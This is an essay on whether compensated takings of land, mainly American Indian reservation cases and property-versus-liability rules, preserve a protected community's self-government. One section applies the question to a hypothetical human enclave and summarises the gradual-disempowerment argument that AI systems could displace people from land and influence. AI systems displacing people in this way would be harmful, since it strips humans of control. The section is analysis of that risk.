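# Whether compensated takings preserve the autonomy of a protected community

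## What a compensated taking is, and what autonomy would have to survive it

In 1877 Congress took the Black Hills of South Dakota from the Sioux tribes. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an award to the tribes of over $100 million, including interest. They have refused the money because, in their view, the land was never for sale (PBS NewsHour, *Why the Sioux Are Refusing $1.3 Billion*, 2011).

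The case raises a general question about communities that hold land under a guarantee from a stronger party. Such a guarantee may let others take the land if they pay for it. If they take it and pay a fair price, does the community still govern itself afterwards? The law has settled terms for the taking and the price, but much less to offer on self-government.

### Taking, buying and paying

Eminent domain is a government's power to take property without the owner's consent, usually on condition that it pays. The US Constitution does not expressly grant this power to the federal government. As the law review note *United States v. Fuller* recounts, the Supreme Court held that a government could not do without it, and the Fifth Amendment implies it by requiring "just compensation" for private property that the government takes. A compensated taking is the loss of land without consent in return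 for money. A farmer whose field lies in the path of a new road can argue about the amount, and perhaps about whether the road serves a public use, but she cannot refuse to give up the field.

In a buyout, the seller agrees to the sale. The US Interior Department ran a large buyout on Indian land after a lawsuit over its management of Indian trust accounts. The settlement gave the department $1.9 billion to buy small inherited shares in land from willing sellers and restore them to tribal ownership, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tribal Lands* (2021).

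The line between a buyout and a taking can blur. In 1944 Congress authorised a system of flood control along the Missouri River, and a decade later it passed an act to obtain 104,420 acres from the Cheyenne River Sioux for one of the dams, the Oahe. The act took effect only if three-quarters of the reservation's adult Indians accepted it, and 75.35 percent of those eligible did. They voted after Congress had already approved the flood control plan, and the U.S. Supreme Court called the acquisition a taking throughout South Dakota v. Bourland (1993), even though the vote made it look like a sale by supermajority. A sensible way to sort such cases is to ask whether the community would have kept its land if it had refused, and to call the deal a buyout if so.

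Just compensation is the payment that the Fifth Amendment requires for a taking. It should be "a full and perfect equivalent for the property taken", a phrase that Justia's *Just Compensation* quotes from the case law. In practice, courts award market value, which is what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller on the date of the taking. The courts valued the Black Hills at $17.1 million as of 1877, and the U.S. Court of Claims' *Sioux Nation of Indians* (1979) added interest on that sum at 5 percent a year. This is about $855,000 annually, so a century of interest makes up most of the award.

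Market value deliberately excludes some of what an owner loses. In Kimball Laundry v. United States (1949), which OpenJurist quotes, the Supreme Court limited payment to value that can pass from one owner to another. An owner's "idiosyncratic attachment" to a place has no such value, and the Court treated its loss as "part of the burden of common citizenship". Lee (2013), in *Just Undercompensation*, reports a wide consensus that owners therefore get too little. The Court's reasoning has a further weakness when applied to a protected community, because it assumes that the owner belongs to the same public as everyone else and shares in what that public gains from the taking, whereas the guarantee was meant to let the community stand somewhat apart.

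### What a reservation is

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from American Indian reservations. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a federal Indian reservation as an area that a treaty, statute or executive order set aside as a tribe's permanent homeland, and where the federal government holds title to the land in trust. This means the United States legally owns the land but must use its ownership for the tribe's benefit. There are about 326 federal reservations. The Navajo Nation's reservation covers 16 million acres, while the smallest, a tribal cemetery in California, covers 1.32 acres. Some of the 574 federally recognised tribes have no reservation.

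Some land inside the boundary may not be trust land but belong outright to individual Indians or to outsiders, often because Congress divided many reservations into private plots after 1887. Trust land makes up less than half of the Cheyenne River Reservation. Lawyers therefore distinguish the reservation, which is an area of authority, from the ownership of any parcel within it.

The tribe is a government within its area. It makes and enforces civil and criminal law, levies taxes, zones land, licenses activities, decides who is a member and can exclude outsiders. State law mostly does not apply there, at least to members. According to the Bureau of Indian Affairs, members are subject only to federal and tribal law unless Congress provides otherwise.

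Congress has authority over the tribe and its land through what lawyers call plenary power over Indian affairs, which the courts have held is broad enough to break treaties. A tribe keeps every power of self-government that it has not given up by treaty and that neither Congress nor the courts have removed, but there is no fixed limit on which powers they can remove.

The federal government often holds the money as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Management of Tribal Trust Funds* (2026) counts about $7.2 billion in 4,300 tribal accounts that a federal bureau manages. Part of this is judgment funds, money that tribes won in court or before a claims commission. The government that holds title to a tribe's land may therefore take the land and then hold the payment for it.

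### Land as an asset and as a jurisdiction

Reservation land is both an asset that people can graze, mine, build on or lease and the area in which the community's own rules apply. Many of the powers just listed are powers over a place, such as zoning it or removing trespassers, and a tribe cannot exercise them over the money it receives for the land.

Money can roughly replace the asset, since other assets also yield income, but it does not replace the jurisdiction. Market value is the price a willing buyer would pay, and it excludes jurisdiction because a private buyer could not acquire it. Someone who buys a ranch gets the grass and the water but no power to tax the neighbours.

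The community could spend the money on new land, but land that a tribe buys as ordinary private property is subject to state and local law and taxes. It generally gets the federal protection that trust land has only if the stronger party, acting through the Secretary of the Interior or Congress, makes a further decision to take it into trust.

In Bourland, the Cheyenne River Sioux had received $10,644,014 for the dam land, which covered lost wildlife and grazing revenue and even the "complete rehabilitation" of resident members. They kept the right to hunt and fish there, and for decades the tribe also enforced its game rules against everyone. In 1988 it announced that it would no longer recognise state hunting licences, and South Dakota sued. The tribe argued that the payment had included nothing for lost licensing revenue, so Congress could not have meant to take the licensing power. This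 is a good argument if one treats compensation as a list of things bought, but the Court rejected it, over two dissents. The act called the sum a "final and complete settlement", and when the tribe lost its right to exclude outsiders from the land, it also lost the power to regulate them there, which rested on that right.

Payment can even count against the community. In 1908 Congress opened 1.6 million acres of the same reservation to homesteaders. Decades later, a tribal member whom South Dakota had imprisoned for a crime committed there argued that the state had no authority to try him because the land was still reservation. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *Solem v. Bartlett* (1984). Under its rule, a reservation keeps its status, whoever owns the plots inside it, until Congress clearly indicates otherwise. But if a statute combines words of surrender with an unconditional commitment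 to pay the tribe, there is an "almost insurmountable presumption" that the reservation shrank. The 1908 act made no such commitment and only had the government sell the land and credit the tribe with the proceeds, and the Court found that the boundaries survived.

The Yankton Sioux had a firmer bargain, a fixed $600,000 for the land they ceded. In South Dakota v. Yankton Sioux Tribe (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court found such terms "precisely suited" to ending reservation status. The tribe with the surer promise of payment had the weaker claim to govern. This comparison has limits, because courts treat payment only as evidence of what Congress intended and also rely heavily on the words of surrender. Still, if a guarantee promises full and unconditional payment but doesn't mention jurisdiction, a court may later treat it as evidence that jurisdiction was part of the sale.

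A community can also lose jurisdiction over its land when it refuses money and keeps title. The Federalist Society recounts that two Native corporations of the Neets'aii Gwich'in gave up the money offered under the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 and took title to their former reservation. The land, about 1.8 million acres, later passed to the tribal government of Venetie. When the tribe tried to collect some $161,000 in tax from a contractor building a school there, Alaska went to court. In *Alaska v. Native Village of Venetie Tribal Government* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the land was not "Indian country", the legal category that includes reservations and on which the power to tax outsiders depended. As Thomson put it in *Tribal Sovereignty*, the Gwich'in "gained full title to the land, but lost the power to govern it".

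### A test for autonomy

If land, money and authority can separate in this way, asking whether a community "survived" a taking is not very useful. The four-part working test below is this reference's own, and no court applies it. Readers can check each part against a statute, a map or a membership roll.

1. Land under the community's own rules. Must a stranger who walks onto the land obey them, and can the community make him leave?
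2. A body that decides for the community. Is there a council or assembly that can bind the members, and do outsiders deal with it?
3. Continuing membership. Do people still belong, and does the community settle for itself who belongs in the next generation?
4. The power to refuse the next taking. If someone comes back for the remaining land, does a refusal stop them?

Language and religion are not on the list. They may well matter more to the people concerned, but they are harder to assess from documents, and a guarantee can do less to protect them.

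A community can pass one part and fail another. On the land under the Oahe reservoir, the Cheyenne River Sioux fail the first part but pass the second and third, since the Court in Bourland confirmed that tribes keep their authority over membership and internal relations. Venetie also fails the first part, even though it has a government and members and owns its land. A landless tribe may have a council and a full membership roll but no land on which to apply its laws. Congress has also "terminated" some tribes, ending the federal government's relationship with them, and only Congress can restore it. A terminated tribe's people and even its council may carry on, but the tribe fails half of the second part because the federal government no longer deals with it as a government.

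The fourth part, the power to refuse a taking, is the hardest to pass. A community that passes the other three parts but fails this one governs itself only until someone with the power to take its land wants it. In the treaty of 1868, the United States promised the Sioux that no cession of reservation land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it. In 1876 a federal commission obtained signatures from about 10 percent, and Congress enacted the cession anyway. The Sioux had a legal right to refuse but could not enforce it. Lawyers call it a property rule when the holder may refuse, and a liability rule when the holder can only collect the price. Read strictly, no tribe in the United States passes this part against Congress. Tribes are in a much stronger position against a state, which has no authority over them unless Congress expressly grants it, so each assessment should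 specify whom the community can refuse.

### Why the question arises for people and AI

A human enclave would be a territory reserved for people and governed by them while AI systems run most of the surrounding economy. None exists. The reason to consider one comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that economies and states serve human wants tolerably well partly because people steer them by voting and spending, but also because these institutions need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems come to do that work better, institutions will no longer need people, and people will have less influence over them. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to keep its citizens content, much as some oil states have little reason now. This could happen without any AI system rebelling. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI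 systems might outcompete people for land and energy, which would create pressure to move land out of human use. That pressure would strain a guarantee that allowed the enclave's land to be taken for compensation. The thesis is an argument about the future and has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

Reservations are a long and well-documented precedent for a people holding land under a stronger party's promise while the balance of power moves against them. European powers first made treaties with the tribes because the tribes were numerous and controlled the resources. As the tribes' numbers fell and the United States grew, their sovereignty eroded. Kulveit and colleagues also draw this comparison, but only for culture. They write that many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more vibrant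 than ever, yet marginal within modern states.

The comparison is imperfect, and some of the differences favor the enclave while others favor the tribes. The United States created some reservations for people it had driven from their homelands, whereas people might choose an enclave and might draft its guarantee while they were still the stronger party. Tribes were peoples with their own law and kinship before anyone guaranteed them anything, whereas an enclave could begin as little more than a group of people living in the same place. American Indians are also US citizens and can vote for the Congress that holds power over their tribes. Enclave residents might have no vote in whatever governs the economy around them, or a vote that no longer has much effect. The stronger party in the American case was also human and kept courts where the weaker party could eventually sue, although the Sioux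 could not bring their claim until Congress let them in 1920.

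## Find out when payment is owed and who can suspend the duty to pay

A tribe that loses land to the United States has no automatic right to just compensation. It has to show that the loss was a taking in the constitutional sense, that the Constitution protects its kind of title, and that some court has authority to hear the claim. Congress has helped determine whether each condition is met, so the United States could often decide whether it owed any money.

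Tribes have also tried to stop takings by arguing that the taker had no right to the land at any price. A lawyer for a protected community would naturally start with this argument, since the community keeps its land if it wins.

### Who may take

In 1884 Congress authorised the Southern Kansas Railway Company to build a railway and telegraph line through the Indian Territory, in what is now Oklahoma. Part of the route crossed the Cherokee Nation, which had about as strong a case for refusing as any tribe could have. The Cherokees owned the land outright under title documents from the United States, and treaties guaranteed them possession and jurisdiction. They argued that they alone therefore held the power of eminent domain in their territory. By the time they asked for an injunction, the company had graded about ten miles of its road.

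In Cherokee Nation v. Southern Kansas Railway (1890), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to stop the railway's work. It held that the treaties recognised the Cherokees as a distinct community, but never as a sovereign with no superior. Full ownership did not protect their land from being taken, because the federal government can also take privately owned land inside the states. The 1888 decision of the District Court, W.D. Arkansas, in *Cherokee Nation v. Southern Kan. R. Co* rested on the same principle, that eminent domain comes with sovereignty and does not depend on how the owner holds the land.

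Commissioners appointed by the President valued the right of way at $93 a mile on the main line and $36 a mile on the branch, or $7,352.94 for about 148 miles. The Cherokee council rejected the award as unjust. The Court allowed the tribe a fresh trial on the amount, but held that the Constitution does not require payment in advance, only a "reasonable, certain, and adequate provision" for paying the owner. The 1884 Act met this standard by making the company deposit double the award during an appeal and withholding title until it paid. The land would also return to the tribe if the company stopped using it for the line. These are decent protections for an owner concerned only with money, but the Cherokees were still arguing that they should not have to sell, and the Act let the company build before that dispute was resolved.

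In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Federal Power Commission v. Tuscarora Indian Nation* (1960), the taker of the Nation's land was the Power Authority of the State of New York, which was one step further removed from Congress. A rock slide had destroyed a hydroelectric plant on the Niagara River in 1956, and the following year Congress directed the Federal Power Commission, which licensed such projects, to license the Authority to build a much larger one. The planned reservoir would cover 1,383 acres of Tuscarora land, 22 percent of the reservation. Congress had not mentioned this land. The Authority relied on a general provision of the Federal Power Act that lets any licensee take the property it needs by eminent domain.

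The same Act allowed the Commission to license a project on a reservation only if it found that the project would not interfere with the reservation's purpose. After long hearings, the Commission found that this project would interfere. The Court of Appeals ruled for the tribe on that basis, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision. It read the Act's definition of "reservation" to include only land that the United States owned or held a property interest in. The Tuscaroras had bought this tract in 1804 with money from the sale of their old lands in North Carolina. Because they owned it outright, the condition did not apply.

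Justice Hugo Black dissented, joined by Chief Justice Warren and Justice Douglas. He wrote that everyone had called the land a reservation for 150 years. The House bill behind the Act already covered land owned by the United States, so he reasoned that the Senate must have meant to protect something more when it added the words "tribal lands embraced within Indian reservations". He saw no reason why Congress would give less protection to tribes that held their own title, and he noted that the Pueblos of New Mexico owned some 700,000 acres in this way. He also argued that the Tuscarora land was not indispensable because other sites existed, although the Commission had found that using them would mean long delays, disruption to other communities and unreasonable expense.

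Black's reading of the text seems the better one, but it got only three votes. An older statute also forbids anyone to acquire tribal land without federal approval. When the Authority offered the Tuscaroras a package worth about $2.4 million, including the replacement of 37 houses, they replied that they could not legally sell without an Act of Congress. The majority held that the statute restrains private buyers but does not bind the United States or its licensees, so the Authority could take the land even though the law stopped the tribe from selling it to the Authority.

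Here, general words in a federal statute about power projects were enough to let a state agency take a fifth of a reservation, despite the tribe's usual protection against states. Someone drafting a guarantee should therefore guard against takings by the stronger party's licensees as well as by the stronger party itself.

### For what purpose

The Fifth Amendment refers to taking property "for public use", and the Cherokees argued that a private company's railway did not qualify. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that a railway is a public highway even if its owners build it for profit. Congress could have built the line itself, but it was free to decide that a company would do it better. The 1884 Act did not have to state its purpose, because the judges could see that the line would serve commerce with the tribes and among the states, especially those directly north and south of the Indian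 Territory.

The Court later stretched public use much further in Kelo v. New London (2005), when it voted five to four to let a Connecticut city take private homes for a redevelopment plan expected to bring jobs and tax revenue. Many states responded with laws against such takings. These laws can restrain a state and its cities but cannot limit Congress's power of eminent domain, so they offer little protection to a community whose guarantee comes from the federal government.

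The test also has a weakness that matters more for a protected community than for an ordinary owner. It requires that the taking serve the wider public, but not that the community itself benefit. The Tuscaroras, for example, lost land to provide electricity for New York and neighbouring states. American law does consider the community's own benefit elsewhere, but there that benefit can relieve the government of the duty to pay.

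### Which land the Constitution protects

A tribe can live on land for centuries and have no constitutional claim to payment when the government takes it. In Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States (1955), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment does not cover "aboriginal" title, which rests only on long occupation. The Court repeated the rule in its 1980 Sioux decision, which it limited to land that Congress had declared, by treaty or other agreement, the Indians were to hold permanently. The Sioux had this kind of title, called recognized title, under their 1868 treaty.

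The right to payment can depend on the kind of document that protects the land, as well as on whether one exists. The three tribes of the Fort Berthold Reservation in North Dakota held land that presidents had set aside by executive order from 1870 onwards. When the tribes sued for compensation, one question on appeal was whether a tract that a president had reserved on his own authority carried any right to payment. Two neighbouring communities in the same country might therefore have quite different claims because one had a treaty and the other had only an order.

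The people with the longest connection to a place may have no right to compensation until the government that wants the place acknowledges that it is theirs, which is backwards from the community's point of view.

### When a forced sale counts as management

Even recognized title does not guarantee payment at full value, because Congress acts toward tribes in two capacities. It owes just compensation when it takes their property as it would anyone else's. But as their trustee, it may sell one asset and hold another in its place without owing damages for the sale.

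The leading case for the trustee view is Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock (1903). An 1867 treaty with the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache tribes required three-quarters of the adult men to sign any cession of land, as did the Sioux treaty a year later. In 1900 Congress ordered the sale of much of the three tribes' reservation based on an agreement with too few signatures. Tribal representatives sued to stop the sale and also alleged fraud. The Court held that Congress could break the treaty and that only Congress could consider the complaints about signatures and fraud.

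The U.S. Supreme Court set out the terms of the 1900 Act when it revisited Lone Wolf in 1980. Each head of a family was to receive at least 320 acres, the tribes kept 480,000 acres of common grazing land, and the government paid $2 million for the rest. In 1903 the Court had called this arrangement "a mere change in the form of investment" of tribal property and presumed that Congress acted in perfect good faith. That description treats the land only as an asset and leaves out the jurisdiction that went with it.

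A later line of cases limited the trustee argument. In Shoshone Tribe v. United States (1937), the Court accepted that Congress had paramount power over tribal land, but held that Congress could not give the land to others or use it for its own purposes without just compensation. Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote, "Spoliation is not management." This left lower courts with two rules and no obvious way to tell which one applied to a particular sale.

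In *Fort Berthold Reservation v. United States* (1968), the U.S. Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the federal government, supplied a way to determine when payment is owed. In 1910 Congress had opened part of the Fort Berthold Reservation without the tribes' agreement. The government sold about 327,000 acres to homesteaders at appraised prices and put the proceeds in an interest-bearing Treasury fund for the tribes. It gave about 29,000 more acres to North Dakota for schools, for which the tribes received $2.50 an acre, and kept three small parcels for public purposes.

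What the tribes could recover depended on whether this was a taking. If it was, they could recover any shortfall between what they had received and the market value, however small, plus interest from the date of the taking. If Congress had acted as trustee, they could recover only if the price was so low that it amounted to fraud, gross negligence or a similar breach of duty, and they would get no interest.

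The court answered with a good-faith test. If Congress tries in good faith to give the tribe the full value of the land, it "merely transmutes the property from land to money" and has acted as a trustee. Otherwise, it has used eminent domain and owes just compensation. Congress cannot act in both roles in the same transaction. Judges applying the test did not need to find malice. In *Confederated Salish and Kootenai Tribes of Flathead Reservation Montana v. United States*, the government had sold tribal land to homesteaders under an Act that allowed the proceeds to go toward an irrigation project serving white settlers as well as Indians. The court held that spending the tribes' money on other people was inconsistent with an effort to give the tribes full value, so there had been a taking.

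The result of the test depends on how hard Congress tried to set a fair price, not on whether the tribe consented. A tribe that objects to the sale throughout is in the same position as one that welcomes it. The more conscientious Congress is about the price, the less the tribe can claim afterwards if the price turns out to be too low.

### How the test worked for the Sioux

When the Black Hills case reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1980, the tribes did not dispute that Congress had the power to take the land in breach of the treaty. They argued only that Congress had to pay for it. The government cited *Lone Wolf* and replied that courts should assume Congress was managing tribal assets whenever they could reasonably conclude that Congress meant to promote the tribe's welfare.

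Justice Harry Blackmun's majority opinion rejected the assumption. He noted that the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache had at least received a definite sum that Congress claimed was adequate. More generally, he thought a presumption of good faith was useless for deciding whether Congress had acted in good faith. Courts should not second-guess Congress's judgment that a measure was best for a tribe, but they had to examine the historical record to find out whether Congress had made that judgment.

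The government's record in the Black Hills was bad. Custer's expedition confirmed in 1874 that the Hills held gold, and by November 1875 President Grant had secretly decided that the Army would stop resisting trespassing miners. That year a federal commission offered the Sioux $6 million for the Hills, or $400,000 a year in rent, and tribal leaders refused to sell for less than $70 million. In August 1876, when many Sioux depended on government rations to survive, Congress voted to stop feeding them unless they gave up the Hills. The Act of 1877 promised rations until the Sioux could support themselves, but only if children attended school and adults living on land suitable for farming worked.

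The Court of Claims had found no evidence that any commissioner, committee or legislator thought these rations were worth as much as the land. Government lawyers pointed out that the United States eventually spent at least $43 million on them over three-quarters of a century, well over twice the land's value in 1877. The Court answered that the test concerns what Congress believed it was giving at the time, and Congress had not expected to feed the Sioux for so long. It also concluded that the rations were compensation for the loss of the hunting life, which Congress had decided the Sioux should leave. This reading of the evidence is reasonable, but it shows how heavily the test depends on the intentions of people who had died decades earlier.

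Seven justices endorsed the good-faith test. Justice Byron White agreed with the lower court's result but did not join the part of the opinion that discussed the test, and he did not explain why.

Justice William Rehnquist dissented alone. In 1942 the Court of Claims had considered the same events and decided that Congress exchanged the Hills for rations and 900,000 acres of grazing land because it thought both sides would benefit. Rehnquist quoted the dissenting judges below, who had asked of the spending on rations, "What else was the money for?" He argued that only the fashion among historians had changed since 1942, and he thought it unfair to judge the men of 1877 by the work of "revisionist" writers.

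The majority rightly replied that Rehnquist had not named a single historian who shared his view of the Black Hills cession, and that the 1942 court had reached its conclusion largely by presuming the good faith that was in question. But he was right that essentially the same facts had produced opposite results. A community whose payment depends on this test cannot know what it is owed until a court has decided whether the government acted in good faith.

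### Which court can hear the claim

All of this assumes that the tribe can get in front of a judge. The United States cannot be sued for money unless it consents, and until 1946 Congress had given no general consent to tribal claims based on treaties. Each tribe had to lobby for an Act of its own. The Fort Berthold tribes obtained one, and Booth (1930), in *Indians of Fort Berthold Indian Reservation in the State of North Dakota*, took up their claim that the government had taken reservation land without consent or payment. The Sioux got theirs in 1920 "after years of lobbying", as the U.S. Supreme Court put it. Its account of what followed gives this sequence:

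| Year | What happened to the Black Hills claim | Years since the taking |
|---|---|---|
| 1877 | Congress takes the Black Hills | 0 |
| 1920 | Congress passes a special Act that lets the Sioux sue | 43 |
| 1923 | The Sioux file their claim in the Court of Claims | 46 |
| 1942 | The court dismisses it as a moral claim that the Fifth Amendment does not protect | 65 |
| 1946 | Congress creates the Indian Claims Commission | 69 |
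| 1950 | The Sioux file again, before the Commission | 73 |
| 1954 | The Commission rules against them | 77 |
| 1958 | The Commission reopens the case, after the Sioux complain of their former lawyer's failings | 81 |
| 1974 | The Commission finds a taking, by four votes to one | 97 |
| 1975 | The Court of Claims holds that its 1942 ruling bars the taking claim | 98 |
| 1978 | Congress waives that objection | 101 |
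| 1979 | The Court of Claims finds a taking and awards interest | 102 |
| 1980 | The Supreme Court affirms | 103 |

The Indian Claims Commission was a special tribunal for old tribal grievances, which operated from 13 August 1946 to 30 September 1978, according to its *Final Report* (1978). It could award damages for unfair and dishonourable dealings even where there had been no constitutional taking, which saved part of the Sioux claim. In 1975 the Court of Claims called the government's conduct a "ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings" and held that the tribes should get at least $17.5 million. But only a taking carried interest, and the court believed that it had already decided the taking question in 1942. Under the doctrine of *res judicata*, a party cannot bring a claim again once a court has finally decided it, even if the court decided it wrongly. Whether the tribes would get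 $17.5 million or, with interest, over $100 million therefore depended on the 1942 judgment.

The judges said that Congress could correct this but they could not. In 1978, Congress passed an Act requiring the Court of Claims to review the taking question afresh and disregard its 1942 ruling. Congress left the outcome open, so the court could have reached the same answer again.

Rehnquist thought this Act was unconstitutional, and his dissent is stronger here than on the history. He wrote that Congress may always change the law or pay a claimant more than a court has awarded, but it may not set aside a final judgment and order a new trial, because that is the job of an appeal court. If Congress believed the Sioux deserved interest, it could have voted them the money. Their lawyer had told the Court that he could not persuade Congress "to go that far".

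The majority, with White agreeing on this point, saw the Act as a waiver. Congress was in effect the defendant, and a defendant can choose not to rely on an earlier victory. The Court had upheld a similar waiver for the Cherokees in 1926. The majority distinguished an 1872 case in which Congress had unconstitutionally tried to make the courts decide pending claims in the government's favour.

If the majority was right, Congress may reopen a case in a tribe's favour whenever it likes, but it doesn't have to. The Sioux needed Congress to act in 1920, 1946 and 1978, and each time it could have declined. Other tribes remained in the same position. On 9 October 1980, Congress passed *Public Law 96-404*, which let the Fort Berthold tribes sue for damages over late payment for land they said the government had taken unconstitutionally. Without that Act, the ordinary time limits for suing the United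 States would have applied.

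## Decide whether the community can refuse or only be paid

The Sioux won their case in the Court of Claims, but the court could only award them money for the Black Hills, not return the land. A guarantee can promise more, but its drafters have to decide whether the community may refuse a taking or only insist on payment for it.

### Three ways to protect land

Lawyers usually discuss this choice in terms from Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). A legal system must first decide who is entitled to a thing, since otherwise the stronger party will take it. It must then decide how to protect that entitlement, and there are three rules for doing so.

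Under a property rule, anyone who wants the land has to buy it at a price the holder accepts. The state decides who owns the land and lets the parties set its price. Under a liability rule, someone may take the land without the holder's agreement by paying a price that a court or another public body sets. The holder cannot stop the transfer by objecting that she would have asked for more. Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not transfer the land even to a willing buyer, or may do so only on certain conditions.

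Eminent domain is a liability rule, but different rules can protect the same land depending on who wants it. In an example from Calabresi and Melamed, a property rule protects a homeowner's house from a neighbour who wants to buy it, only a liability rule protects it from the government, and an inalienability rule applies if he tries to sell it while drunk. Unfortunately for the Tuscaroras, an inalienability rule barred them from selling their land to New York's power authority, but only a liability rule protected it if the authority wanted to take it.

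Calabresi and Melamed gave several reasons for protecting people by forbidding them to sell. A sale can harm outsiders, as when a landowner sells to a polluter and the neighbours are too numerous to pay him not to. People may also want to keep themselves from a choice they expect to regret, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. Lawmakers sometimes act from paternalism, believing they know better than the seller what is good for him. A ban on sales also always makes some people richer and others poorer, and that may be its real purpose, whatever its supporters claim. For a protected community, the outsiders who matter most are members not yet born, who would lose the land in a sale they had no say in.

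### One piece of land under two rules

Suppose a piece of land has a market value of 100, but the community that lives on it would not give it up for less than 160. The table shows what happens when the land is worth 130 to a taker and when it is worth 400.

| Value to the taker | Rule | Outcome | Taker gains | Community gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | Liability rule, price 100 | Land taken | 30 | −60 | −30 |
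| 130 | Property rule | No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | Liability rule, price 100 | Land taken | 300 | −60 | 240 |
| 400 | Property rule, gains split evenly | Sale at 280 | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| 400 | Property rule, talks fail | No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the liability rule, the taker who values the land at 130 gets it, even though its holders value it more. The same would happen with any taker whose value fell between 100 and 160. The property rule prevents this, because no such taker would offer enough.

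A court could also set the price at 160, the community's own valuation, so that a taker who valued the land at 130 would lose money by taking it. Part of the problem with the liability rule is therefore just that the price is wrong, but correcting the price would not make the two rules equivalent. If the taker values the land at 400 and pays 160, the community is as well off as before and the taker keeps the whole surplus of 240. Under the property rule, the price could fall anywhere between 160 and 400, depending on how well each side bargains.

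In *Just Enough*, Fennell (2013) lists three things that market value leaves out: the owner's attachment to the property beyond its market price, her chance to share in the surplus, and her autonomy in choosing when to sell. In the example, the attachment is worth 60 and the surplus is 240, but the table has no column for autonomy.

Some scholars would rather improve the price than grant a veto. *Public Ruses* (Krier and Serkin 2004) proposes that when a government takes land and passes it to someone else without a real public purpose, the owner's compensation should be based on the gain from the transfer. This tests whether the transfer produces any surplus. It would help the community considerably if the taker values the land at 400. If the taker values it at 130, an award of that full amount would still leave the community 30 short, although a taker who expected such an award would have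 no reason to go ahead.

### The case for forcing a sale

Calabresi and Melamed explained the need for liability rules with an imaginary tract called Guidacres, which 1,000 people own in 1,000 identical parcels. A neighbouring town of 100,000 people wants to put a park there, and each citizen would pay $100 for it, so the park is worth $10 million to the town. The owners value their parcels at $8,000 each, or $8 million in all. A sale could benefit everyone, but the owners can guess that the town would pay more than $8,000 a parcel. If enough of them hold out for more than $10,000, the total price goes above $10 million and the town doesn't build the park.

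The town has a similar problem raising the money, because a citizen who wants the park can pretend not to and let the others pay. A public body can avoid both problems by setting a price for the land and taxing the citizens.

Bargaining is also expensive when it works. Suppose it costs $1.5 million to get the owners to reveal the lowest price they would accept and to keep non-payers out of the park. The park still goes ahead, since $9.5 million is less than $10 million. But if a public valuation would have cost less than $1.5 million, the difference is wasted.

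Another part of the argument from public need is that owners benefit from the system that occasionally takes their land. Richard Epstein, a legal scholar whom Fennell cites, called these benefits "implicit in-kind compensation". On this view, each landowner has in effect accepted the risk of a forced sale in exchange for living in a society that can build roads. It therefore isn't unfair to pay an owner somewhat less than her land is worth to her, because roads across other people's land have already partly compensated her.

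Giving every landowner a veto over every road would probably be a mistake, but these arguments apply less well to a protected community. The owners of Guidacres fail to reach a deal because there are a thousand of them and they cannot coordinate. A tribe whose council can bind its members is a single owner, so a taker has to deal with only one party.

The holdout problem returns when a project has to cross the land of several communities. Suppose a railway is worth 1,000 to its builder and must cross ten territories, each of which would lose 60. The communities would lose 600 in total, so the railway would create a surplus of 400. But if each community demands 110 for its consent, the builder would have to pay 1,100 and won't build the railway. A single community can also lose a deal by asking for too much. If it wrongly guesses that the taker in the table would pay 450 and insists on that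 price, it forgoes the 120 that an even split would have brought.

Some needs, such as a levee that must go up before a flood arrives, leave no time to bargain. A guarantee can allow for these with a narrow emergency exception. Reservoirs and railways take years to plan, so there is usually plenty of time to ask the community first.

The imaginary bargain over roads also depends on everyone being about equally likely to lose. Fennell notes that this reciprocity is missing if powerful private parties regularly use eminent domain against weaker people. To check this for a protected community, one could compare how often others have taken its land for their projects with how often it has gained from land taken elsewhere.

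A property rule also has a weakness, because it only helps a holder who has the means to refuse. Calabresi and Melamed pointed out that what people will accept for a thing depends partly on how rich they are. Few Sioux men signed away the Black Hills in 1876, even under the threat of losing their rations, but a guarantee should not depend on people being willing to starve. A veto means little if the party that wants the land also controls the community's food or income.

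### Whether being paid protects autonomy

It is odd to say that a rule protects someone's right to her land when it lets other people take the land. Coleman and Kraus (1986), in *Rethinking the Theory of Legal Rights*, turn this into an objection on behalf of what they call the classical liberal theory, which holds that a right to a thing consists in control over it. A liability rule keeps the holder's welfare at its old level and deters takers who would not pay, but it gives control to the taker, however high the price.

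Coleman and Kraus do not accept the objection in this form. In their view, a right initially does little more than mark an interest that the law wants to treat as special, and it has no definite content until a rule supplies it. A property rule gives the holder a claim that nobody take the land without her agreement, while a liability rule gives her only a claim to be paid. Paying her in full under a liability rule therefore respects her right. Whether she ought to have had the stronger claim depends on what the law is trying to achieve, not on the meaning of the word "right".

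Coleman and Kraus seem to be correct about this, but their answer offers little reassurance to someone drafting a guarantee, because a liability rule is the wrong rule if the aim is to preserve self-government. However strongly a document declares a community's right to its land, it gives the community only a right to money if it lets others take the land at a price set by a court. A drafter who cared only about welfare might also want a veto, since Coleman and Kraus add that control is sometimes the best way to promote welfare, as in the example of the taker who valued the land at 130.

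Another possibility is to pay for the lost autonomy. Lee would give each displaced person the same lump sum, arguing that people's autonomy has equal worth however much their houses cost. Fennell doubts that money can compensate for lost autonomy at all, though she doesn't think every loss of it calls for a remedy. She divides an owner's autonomy into the option to keep living in a place and the option to hold it as an investment for as long as the owner likes. Both writers have homeowners in mind. A protected community also loses the place where its law applies, and a lump sum for each member would not go to the body that made that law.

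Garnett (2006), in *The Neglected Political Economy of Eminent Domain*, argues that more generous compensation can do harm when a taking has a doubtful public purpose, because high payments may weaken political resistance to a project that deserved to fail. This is a practical worry for any community that relies on public sympathy, since outsiders may stop objecting once they hear that the price was good. Some of the harm of a taking also persists however much the owners receive, because it is not a matter of being left worse off.

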